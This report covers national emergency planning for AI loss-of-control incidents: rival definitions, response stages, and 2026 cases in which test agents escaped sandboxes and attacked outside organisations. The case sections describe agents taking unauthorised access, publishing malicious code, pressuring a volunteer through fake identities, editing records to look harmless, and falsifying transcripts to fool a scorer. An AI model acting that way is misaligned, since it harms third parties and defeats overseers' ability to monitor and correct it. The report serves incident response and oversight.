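# National emergency planning for AI loss-of-control incidents

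## What a loss-of-control incident is and what emergency planning adds

Loss of control is a situation in which one or more AI systems act outside effective human control. Experts disagree about how severe and lasting the situation must be to count. Emergency planning covers what happens once it has begun: who detects it, who makes decisions, who can switch systems off, and how affected services are restored. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised the worry decades ago, but most plans for responding date from 2025 and 2026.

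Planners are mostly concerned with agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited supervision. An agent may write and run code, send messages or spend money. The companies that train the most capable systems are called frontier developers.

### From detection to recovery

Planners have borrowed their sequence of response steps from computer security. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists detection, verification, containment, threat neutralisation and recovery, and matches these to the incident-handling cycle that NIST, the US standards agency, wrote for ordinary cyber incidents. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the US policy institute RAND, treats escalation separately. It found no clear thresholds for when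 an incident should trigger an emergency response.

Suppose a company leaves an agent working overnight on a long programming task. Detection happens when a monitor or someone outside the company notices that the agent has been contacting a server it had no legitimate reason to contact. Verification means checking whether the agent really did this, since a human intruder or a faulty log could produce the same evidence. Escalation passes the decision to someone with more authority. The engineer on shift calls a manager, and in a serious enough case the company calls the government. Containment stops the agent from acting or spreading further, for instance by halting its process and cutting its network connection. Neutralisation removes the threat so that the connection can safely be restored. Recovery repairs the damage and returns systems to service.

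Gruetzemacher insists that containment and neutralisation are separate steps. If responders lift containment before they have removed the threat, it is uncontained again. Where several agents have triggered one another by accident, disabling whatever linked them may be enough to neutralise the threat. A system that works against its responders is harder to neutralise, because a dormant copy could survive on another machine and restart once the network is restored.

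Real events would not follow this order. Some incidents could unfold too fast for humans to make decisions, so Gruetzemacher wants the response to work even when detection and verification work badly. In practice, somebody would have to authorise certain actions in advance, before anyone knows what is going on.

Most AI safety work aims to prevent loss-of-control incidents. Alignment research tries to give systems goals that match human intentions, and AI control research tries to keep a system harmless even if its goals are wrong. Emergency planning assumes that both have failed. It still overlaps with prevention, because a developer that wants to terminate an agent in an emergency must have built the means to do so months before. The ten voluntary practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) therefore begin with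 preparation, then cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. But an emergency plan also settles questions that better alignment does not, such as whom a duty officer should call.

The frontier developer would usually notice an incident first. Somani and colleagues point out that detection depends on developers' own tests before release and monitoring afterwards, with limited outside checks. Cloud providers matter because they rent out the data centres where many agents run. Gruetzemacher counts data centres and networks among the five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to survive. Cyber agencies deal with the part of an incident that reaches other people's computers. In the United States these are chiefly CISA, which defends civilian networks and infrastructure, and the NSA, the signals intelligence agency.

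AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would supply technical judgement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) records that South Korea's institute has loss of control within its mandate, while the American centre has concentrated on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That centre, now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. It co-wrote the October 2026 practices, so its work now extends to loss of control too.

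Five dates mark how the proposals developed:

- June 2024: CISA holds the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents, a four-hour rehearsal in which more than 50 experts talk through a simulated crisis, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024).
- July 2025: Somani and colleagues at RAND call for a shared definition, escalation protocols and rapid containment measures.
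- November 2025: Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts incidents by degree and recommends emergency response plans that officials can enact easily.
- February 2026: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank, publishes a report on how the British government can govern the risk, which Longterm Wiki lists under 3 February. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) appears the same month.
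- October 2026: NIST, the NSA and CISA issue their voluntary practices.

The 2024 exercise reflects an earlier way of thinking, in which the AI was something an attacker might damage. According to SecurityWeek, the organisers concentrated on incidents that jeopardise the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability of the AI system" or of things connected to it. In the October 2026 practices, the AI itself is the source of the trouble.

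### Rival definitions

Somani and colleagues define loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. The oversight condition is easy to meet, since small failures of oversight are common. The condition about consequences is vague, because two competent officials could easily disagree about whether a given failure could have ended in catastrophe.

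The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of international experts, sets a much higher bar. AI systems must be operating "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether a very costly but feasible recovery counted. The 2026 wording includes such cases. The 2026 report adds three conditions for such a scenario: the AI has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The report treats the unwanted behaviour of present-day systems separately, as a reliability problem.

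The US agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implied policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers measures that set the limits of the task or maintain human oversight. An incident can occur in development, testing or use, and it need not be catastrophic or harm anyone outside the company. The agencies also define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

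They distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without instructions. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves machinery it should have left alone, has caused a control incident without hacking anything.

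SI stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order uses the term for AI in general, while most people in the field use it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies still wrote "AI". The October practices are aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so in that document SI amounts to frontier AI. An ordinary coding agent of 2026 could cause an SI control incident, even though it is not a superintelligence in the older sense.

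Legislators have mostly defined loss of control broadly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists seven kinds of behaviour, any of which would count as loss of control, including operating "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Safety engineers in other industries would find that breadth natural. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) draws on a tradition in which control is lost whenever a system with safety controls leaves its safe limits, even if every component works as designed.

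### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to bring order to this by reviewing 130 works on loss of control from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They applied three filters. A passage had to contain a scenario, meaning a detailed causal story or argument. The scenario had to fit at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control, including the EU's and the 2025 Safety Report's. Its outcome had to be concrete enough for the researchers to estimate its cost in money. Forty scenarios passed the second filter and 12 passed the third. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics and two involve disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four cover a large war, a cyber incident, an economic shock and the manipulation of people.

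The researchers then placed the 12 on a graph. One axis is severity: how many people the event affects, and how badly. The other is persistence, the difficulty of interrupting the harm, which includes stopping the AI from doing more and halting whatever process it has already set off. Money stands in for both, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

An event that costs $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold rise in cost adds about 7 points. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion and scores about 71.

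Two cut-offs divide the graph. The lower one comes from a 2011 US government exercise, the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which set the threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data at $1 billion in losses. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly $1.4 billion, or a score of 62. The upper cut-off is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Events below the lower cut-off are classed as Deviation. They cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Apollo's examples are a coding agent that wiped a company's production database against instructions, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Bounded LoC (loss of control) covers events between the two cut-offs, where the damage is great and containment is difficult but possible. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall there. The other four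 are extinction scenarios and make up Strict LoC, which is total and permanent. Apollo uses the term "loss of control" only for the Bounded and Strict degrees.

This vocabulary is useful, and later writers have built on it, but it is less reliable as a measurement. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate on both axes, and the graph shows only one number per scenario. An agent that copied itself to a machine nobody could find and then did nothing would be about as persistent as anything in the literature, but it would be classed as Deviation because it would cost almost nothing. An emergency planner would surely want to know about it immediately. The researchers concede that severity and persistence need not match, and they invite better methods.

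The lower cut-off is also a choice. The same 2011 assessment used $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, which would give a score of 54. Apollo also infers from the literature that the term is not meant for smaller events, because no concrete scenario fell under the line. But people who write scenarios about AI tend to write about disasters, so the absence of minor ones may reflect their interests more than where a government should start paying attention.

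### Causes, and whose control it is

According to Gruetzemacher, CLTR researchers Whittlestone and Hobbs (2026) build their threat model from three components: misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment. Misalignment means that a system tends to behave in ways that conflict with what people intended. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down, so the danger comes from incorrigibility. Empowerment is how much a system can affect the world through its access, permissions and resources.

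The model overlaps with the Safety Report's three conditions, but it treats whether shutdown works as a separate question, and that question matters most to responders. Staff can't fix misalignment in an afternoon, but they can find out within minutes whether an agent stops when told to, and they can remove its empowerment by revoking its passwords and network access. A misaligned agent is a minor problem if it accepts shutdown, and even if it resists, the problem stays within the laboratory as long as the agent has no way of reaching the outside world.

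*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost all writers describe the loss without first saying what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, control is mainly about people getting what they need, and only secondarily about commanding machines. For example, a farmer with a fine harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. Control requires four things, any of which can fail. A person or group must be able to set and reset goals, and must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and subordinate parts whose goals fit the overall goal.

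On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone can put their goals out of reach. AI far below superintelligence can cause such a loss, and Chin and colleagues argue that the potential for this has existed for a long time. They also define control relative to a person or group and to a level, so a company can lose control of a project while its country is unaffected. The definition is helpful for thinking about causes, but it can't serve on its own as a trigger for a national response, because software is always keeping someone from reaching a goal. An official would still have to specify whose goals matter and how large the failure must be.

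### Four cases

The definitions come apart when they meet particular events.

| Case | Somani and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | NIST, NSA and CISA | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes a misconfigured sandbox | If the result could be catastrophic | No, if the developer can stop it cheaply | Yes | Yes, for the developer |
| A malicious prompt hijacks an agent | Arguable | No, the attacker has control | No, the attacker instructed it | Yes, for the agent's owner |
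| Criminals run an open-weight model | Arguable | No, unless the criminals lose control too | No, if it does as they ask | Yes, for victims, if disruption is great enough |
| Society slowly becomes dependent on AI and cannot reverse it | Doubtful | No, the experts set it aside | No | Yes |

In the first case, an agent escapes from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a tested system away from real networks. Someone has set up the sandbox's network rules wrongly, and the agent finds the gap and reaches the internet, as agents did in escapes that developers disclosed in 2026. This clearly meets the US agencies' definition, because their examples include exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". If a monitor had blocked the agent at the gap, it would be a near-miss. The escape does not yet meet the Safety Report's definition, provided the developer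 can halt the agent without much difficulty or expense. Apollo would call it Deviation. It is unclear whether the EU wording covers the escape. Read literally, it does, but Stix and colleagues argue that the Code deals with systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. Under RAND's definition, the answer depends on what the agent might have done while it was out, and that changes with every more capable model.

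Hijacking works through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database that the agent reads, and the agent then acts against its user. The US agencies do not count this as loss of control. The agent is following the attacker's instructions, so its actions are not "uninstructed", and the event is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The Safety Report reaches a similar result for a different reason, which is that a hijacked agent is still under someone's control, namely the attacker's.

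The distinction between an agent following a hidden instruction and one acting on its own is clear in principle but hard to apply during an incident. Monitoring can show that an agent is doing something it shouldn't, but investigators may need days to establish why. A plan that sends the two cases to different teams would require responders to know the cause before anyone has investigated it. It is more sensible to handle both cases identically at first and separate them once the cause is known.

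Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model, so its developer cannot switch it off. If criminals run one and it does what they ask, both the US agencies and the Safety Report's experts would call this misuse. Apollo's account also suggests misuse, because it attributes loss of control to malfunctions. The EU phrase about humans losing the ability to "shut down a model" is harder to apply, because the criminals can still shut down their copy but the developer cannot.

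A crime committed with an AI model could become a loss-of-control incident if the criminals set the model running and then cannot, or will not, stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expressly counts deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems as a route to loss of control. In such a case, there might be no developer monitoring the model, and the operator would be unlikely to report the incident. Somani and colleagues flag open models as a detection problem for much the same reason.

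Experts disagree most about whether slowly growing dependent on AI counts as loss of control. The Singapore document includes passively ceding control in its definition. A footnote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the discussion to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and leaves over-reliance to a different chapter. Gruetzemacher uses the Safety Report's definition verbatim but counts over-dependence as accidental, rather than adversarial, loss of control. Apollo excludes disempowerment because its outcomes are too uncertain to quantify. Chin and colleagues would readily include it as an inability to reset goals.

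Excluding dependence on AI from emergency planning seems right, though the problem is not minor. Dependence has no clear starting point, a duty officer cannot verify it, and there is no single system to contain. It still matters to a plan because it increases the harm that every other measure would cause. Gruetzemacher observes that leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know the harm from it will be manageable, and a shutdown would do more harm in a country that cannot run its hospitals or food supply without AI.

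### What the choice does to a plan

A narrow definition produces a plan for catastrophe that grants severe powers, has few users and gets no practice. Gruetzemacher defends the narrow definition on the ground that catastrophic cases merit different treatment, and suggests that many of them would be easier to detect than lesser ones. But responders learn whether control will be "extremely costly or impossible" to regain by trying to regain it, so a plan that starts only then starts after the easier options have gone.

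The plan would also prepare for something that many experts doubt will happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds such scenarios only weakly plausible, though it still supports continued monitoring. Officials with limited budgets might reasonably make such a plan their lowest priority.

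A definition can also be too broad. If every agent that oversteps its task counts as a loss-of-control incident, a national desk will receive so many reports of deleted databases and unwanted purchases that people will stop responding. Stix and colleagues worry about this kind of "crying wolf". But a broad definition also gives responders real events to learn from, and it includes cases where an agent has got somewhere it should not be but has done no damage so far.

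A plan can use both definitions if they serve different purposes. A broad definition that includes near-misses suits the duty to record and report, while a narrow one suits the power to shut down a data centre or cut a network. Apollo Research argues similarly for different legal obligations at each degree of loss of control, and warns that confusing the degrees risks overreaction to small failures and poor preparation for serious ones. A severity scale would connect the two definitions, with agreed thresholds at which an incident moves up a level. The October 2026 practices call for companies to set up their own severity scoring, but the agencies list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. Until a common scale exists, two developers could both follow the guidance and still grade the same escape differently.

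## The 2026 escapes from test environments and how they were handled

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents they were testing had attacked real organisations. More cases came out in August and September. The largest cases began in cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems. Testers often switch off the filters that normally block hacking to see everything the model can do.

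| Case | When the agents were active | Who noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July outside OpenAI, and until 19 July inside it | Hugging Face first, OpenAI a week later | Hugging Face cut access on 13 July; OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July |
| Anthropic's four incidents | January 2026 onwards | Anthropic, from old transcripts | One agent stopped by itself; no account describes anyone intervening |
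| AISI's own tests | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security team | Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert |
| Australian health statistics portal | June | OpenAI told Australia 84 days later | Not public |
| German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | OpenAI employees knew for weeks | Not public |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never meant to release, on a set of 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they escaped through a shared server inside OpenAI that they all could download software from.

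Staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's August technical report. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the shared server, and on 26 May some agents reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both around then. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

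The agents' activity brought the server down on 4 July. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and rebuilt it with the known security holes fixed. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

Gruetzemacher's distinction between containment and neutralisation fits this episode. The responders had repaired a server, but the agents still tended to look for ways around whatever blocked them, and they found another flaw. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

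The agents then attacked Hugging Face. According to the company's corrected figures, cited in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the campaign ran for about four and a half days from 9 July, and the agents spent the last two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. They took about 17,600 actions. Most failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the agents still copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

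Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, using an AI system that sorts real threats from routine security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a responder from an attacker. No planner seems to have foreseen this obstacle. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The disclosure advises other defenders to have such a model ready.

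On 16 July Hugging Face announced the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement. It still did not know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents inside OpenAI's network read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them. The two companies had not suspected until then that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July and later reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

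Nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. A victim without an AI company's defences might have taken much longer to notice.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which scans agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Even if that is true, a change to the rules for staff looks more important, because in June an alarm did go off and people decided to carry on. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

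### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. Its model, Claude, had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The tests ran in an outside evaluation company's environment, which a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Claude had been told in its instructions that there was no connection.

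*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on fifteen systems belonging to people with no part in the test. Before publishing it, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack, and "not okay", if the internet were real, but it concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four runs. BTW Media reports that one agent did stop by itself after concluding that the account it had reached was unrelated to its task.

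Anthropic later said that its search had also missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts showed a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system.

BTW Media argues against treating three incidents in 141,006 runs as a failure rate, since the runs differed in model, task and configuration. The missed incident is another reason for caution, because AI agents reading transcripts can find only the incidents they have access to and recognise.

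The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, published after a wider search, reported that all four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside company, Irregular. Meta had a similar incident. The Next Web also reported that Irregular regarded the Meta and Anthropic cases as the result of a misconfigured environment rather than a sandbox escape. The distinction matters for deciding who was at fault, but it matters less for detection, because in both kinds of case an agent was acting on a real network without its developer's knowledge.

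Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

### The UK institute's own incident

AISI responded fastest of the group once it knew something was wrong. On the morning of 28 July, its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. Within minutes, the evaluation team began examining the agent's activity, and it found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a public software project. AISI declared a security incident, ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It contacted GitHub, which hosts the project, and other affected parties, and published its findings on 4 August.

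AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. IST's analysis of 6 August gives a total of 17, with 15 from Mythos 5, so AISI appears to have revised its count. In the worst sequence, an agent created fake identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept the code, but the volunteer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

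AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had judged this practice acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, so staff noticed the activity only three days after it began, through general security monitoring. AISI contained the incident well but did a poor job of detecting it, even though it would advise the British government in a larger incident.

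### Cases disclosed since August

On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health scheme. This could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026). The agent had been researching healthcare costs in June. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later.

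Albanese and OpenAI disagree about what happened. Albanese said the agent had worked around repeated refusals, reached non-public files and written files to an internal server. OpenAI acknowledged that its model had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but its published account does not confirm that the agent wrote files. Both say there is no evidence that the agent accessed personal records.

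The OpenAI agent may not have hacked the Australian Medicare portal. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived versions of the site and found that its own code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent may simply have followed that direction. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it unclear whether the event was a hack in the normal sense.

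By then the government's response included a task force, a parliamentary inquiry and a possible referral to the federal police. Neither side had released the agent's logs, so Australia had escalated the case before anyone outside could verify it. OpenAI's delay had made verification harder. Even if the website turns out to have been at fault, its owners ran a misconfigured public service for nearly three months when OpenAI could have told them about the problem.

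The German wiki case is the clearest failure to disclose. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked the site earlier in the year, much like what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees acknowledged that they had known for weeks that the agents were targeting the wiki.

The Next Web wrote that no regulator had caught any of the incidents and that the companies themselves had disclosed them all. The wiki case is an exception to the claim about disclosure, and Hugging Face announced its own breach before OpenAI knew of any connection. The fact that regulators caught none of the incidents is more worrying for a national plan, because governments had no independent way to learn of them and depended on companies, victims and reporters.

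A much smaller case came from ordinary use. Australia's signals intelligence agency (ASD, 2026) described an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system without approval so that its user could reserve classes early. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The incident was too small to need a national response, but the behaviour was similar to that in the escapes from test environments, even though no tester had switched off safeguards to measure hacking skill.

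### Official follow-up

American officials responded mainly by writing letters. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing. They were concerned that the agents had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently not detected them in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

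In a letter on 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also asked it to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could run one responsibly. The last request is understandable, but if developers stop measuring how well their models can hack, neither they nor governments will know what an escaped model could do.

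On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection laws. Representative Greg Casar had also led dozens of members of Congress in demanding more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 2 September the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) judged both companies' replies inadequate. Casar complained in his letter to OpenAI that the company had not released the agents' logs. Two other members had already introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI shutdowns.

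These were all inquiries into events that were already over. Hugging Face had reported its breach to the FBI, but no public account describes a government agency helping to stop any of the agents, except in the AISI incident, where AISI was running the test itself. The incidents are therefore little evidence of how well a government would respond if a company asked for help during one.

OpenAI invited three outside reviewers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, who spent six days at its offices studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board during the attack period, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of the runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the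 reviewers could not determine. The campaign therefore began to wind down before Hugging Face cut off access, possibly without anyone having decided to stop it.

OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could redact non-public information. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, the earlier incidents in training or the later compromise of its own network. The reviewers took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also said they did not want to deter companies from inviting outsiders in future. These limits do not discredit their findings about the agents, but the public still has to rely on OpenAI's account of the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

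About 7% of the transcripts that the reviewers evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they concern different records. Still, a responder who relies on transcripts to establish what an agent did would want to know which records the agent could alter.

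METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious incidents. It had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers misbehaved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Faulty tests or loss of control?

OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and there is good evidence for this. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It had run every destructive cloud command in simulation mode. OpenAI also found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT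 made its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

Better tests and stronger sandboxes would be the remedy if that were the whole explanation, but it only partly fits AISI's incident. Although an error in some of AISI's prompts had led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, agents in other runs misbehaved with the instructions they needed.

Others treated the events as the start of something new. IST placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases at Level 2 on its 0-to-5 loss-of-control scale. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called the Hugging Face incident a "historic inflection point". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described it as a "warning shot" and reported researchers' warnings that better security alone would not prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

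OpenAI's own investigation provides the best support for this view. It found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems became more common during one training run because the training sometimes rewarded them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. The problem has not obviously gone away with newer models. On 28 September, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

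These two readings are compatible, because one is mainly about why the agents acted as they did and the other is about whether anyone was in control of them at the time. However narrow the agents' goal was, the Hugging Face intrusion counts as a control incident under the US agencies' definition, though not as loss of control under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A narrow goal is not very reassuring in any case, since agents that were only trying to pass a test gained administrator control over parts of two companies' networks.

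### Shutting the agents down

None of these disclosures describes an AI that resisted a sustained attempt to shut it down. OpenAI and AISI both ended their runs when they decided to, and neither reported any resistance from the agents. No agent is known to have copied its own model to outside computers. The cases therefore don't show whether anyone could contain a system that was trying to avoid shutdown.

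The escapes show that stopping a run may not be enough. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left on the shared server and used them to regain administrator control. One of AISI's agents left messages and accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. These agents were still working on their assigned tasks, but as with a dormant copy, responders have to find and remove what earlier agents left behind.

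OpenAI also took a while to find every copy of a model. By 23 July, it had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family and locking away the models. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI was searching its own systems for a model that only a few employees used and that was not hiding.

The decision to shut down was also unusually easy. The agents were running in research systems, and OpenAI reported no effect on its products, so responders could stop everything without cutting off customers. The choice would be much harder if millions of people were using the model. Even so, OpenAI's staff let the test run on 27 June, when stopping it would have lost them only some research time.

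## Detecting an incident

OpenAI staff received an alarm on 27 June but misjudged it. According to IST, the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents shared several conditions, including a lack of real-time monitoring, disabled safety filters and a route to the internet. Verma argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (December 2026) that the ability to detect loss of control still had not kept pace with what AI can do.

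A warning could come from tests before release, the developer's monitoring, cloud records, a victim's security staff, an employee or the public, but none of these is enough by itself.

### Tests and monitoring at the developer

Pre-deployment evaluations are tests that a developer or a government institute runs before a model's release. They can show what the model can do, and something of how it tends to behave, while few people are using it. But the results go out of date quickly. According to IST, OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had encountered the same sandbox weakness that its agents exploited in July, but had given up. Results from those earlier models would have been falsely reassuring about later ones.

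Monitoring during use is more direct. A developer can record every command an agent issues and the reasoning it writes down, which nobody outside the company can do. IST describes an OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could post its work publicly on GitHub. People on GitHub could have mistaken the post for an ordinary contribution, because only OpenAI had the instruction that the model was breaking.

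However, the Institute for Security and Technology cites research showing that models do not always disclose their actual reasoning in the reasoning they write out. And when a developer's monitoring detects a problem, a government learns of it only if the developer reports it.

### Cloud and computing-power records

A cloud provider has records of who rents its machines, how heavily they use the processors and how much data goes in and out, but it usually doesn't know what a customer's agent is trying to do. These records would be most useful for detecting a rogue deployment, in which an AI runs somewhere without its developer's permission. Such an AI needs processors, and somebody has to pay for them. The parameters of a frontier model also take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so copying them would show up as a large transfer if anyone was monitoring the traffic.

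METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* suggests that loss-of-control incidents are worth preparing for. It highlights incidents that came close to the severity needed for a minimal rogue deployment, although METR thinks the agents it has observed are far from capable of a deployment that could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

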